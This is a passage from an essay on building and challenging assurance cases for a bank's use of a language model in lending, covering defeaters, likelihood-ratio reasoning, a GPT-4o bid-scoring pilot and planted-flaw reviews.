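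Prescriptive rules, such as a minimum time per file or a ban on unannounced model changes, would help with known problems. They are less useful for faults nobody has seen yet, and lenders have little experience with language models. The bank will also have some argument for relying on its model whether or not it writes one down, and a written argument at least lets an outsider find the step that fails. But the objection shows that the bank should organise the work around attempts to defeat the argument.

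Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of an argument a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) distinguishes evidence that is too weak for a claim from evidence that contradicts it, and recommends asking how well each piece of evidence would also fit the opposite claim. This can be put in numbers. The odds that a claim is true, after seeing evidence E, are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(E if the claim is true) / P(E if the claim is false)

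Suppose the bank starts with a 50% probability that the €410 debt caused a recommendation to refuse. Suppose also that officers would find this reason convincing 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it weren't. Their approval would then raise the probability only to 51%. A second test is to delete the debt. If this would reverse the recommendation 90% of the time when the debt had caused it and 15% of the time otherwise, a reversal would raise the probability from 50% to 86%.

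*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until its authors have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. The search for defeaters can be biased, as *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) points out, and reviewers' expertise varies. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore recommends recording the reasons for each doubt, and especially for dismissing one, so that others can check them. It also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour, which is a good reason not to put a single percentage at the top of the bank's case.

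Lee and colleagues' assurance case for a government pilot shows what a challenger should look for. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of two people who score bids for contracts. The top claim is that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. On 200 invented bids, the two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a human and the model. There was no agreed right answer, so this comparison measured consistency, not correctness. A human and a model that both undervalue small firms would agree perfectly. The evidence might support a claim that the new process is about as consistent as the old one, but safety and fairness would need other tests.

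Haddon-Cave's review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that safety engineers already expect a good case to start from hazards. Changing the name would matter less than having people who don't benefit from the model's approval search for defeaters, and letting them delay that approval.

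The bank could also measure how well those people find flaws. It could plant ten flaws in a copy of the case, such as a test on the wrong model version or a claim with no evidence, and ask them to find as many flaws as they can. If they found six of the ten planted flaws and nine real ones, the bank could roughly estimate that the case had 15 real flaws and that six remained. That estimate is probably too low, since planted flaws, like planted faults in a model, may be easier to find than real ones.
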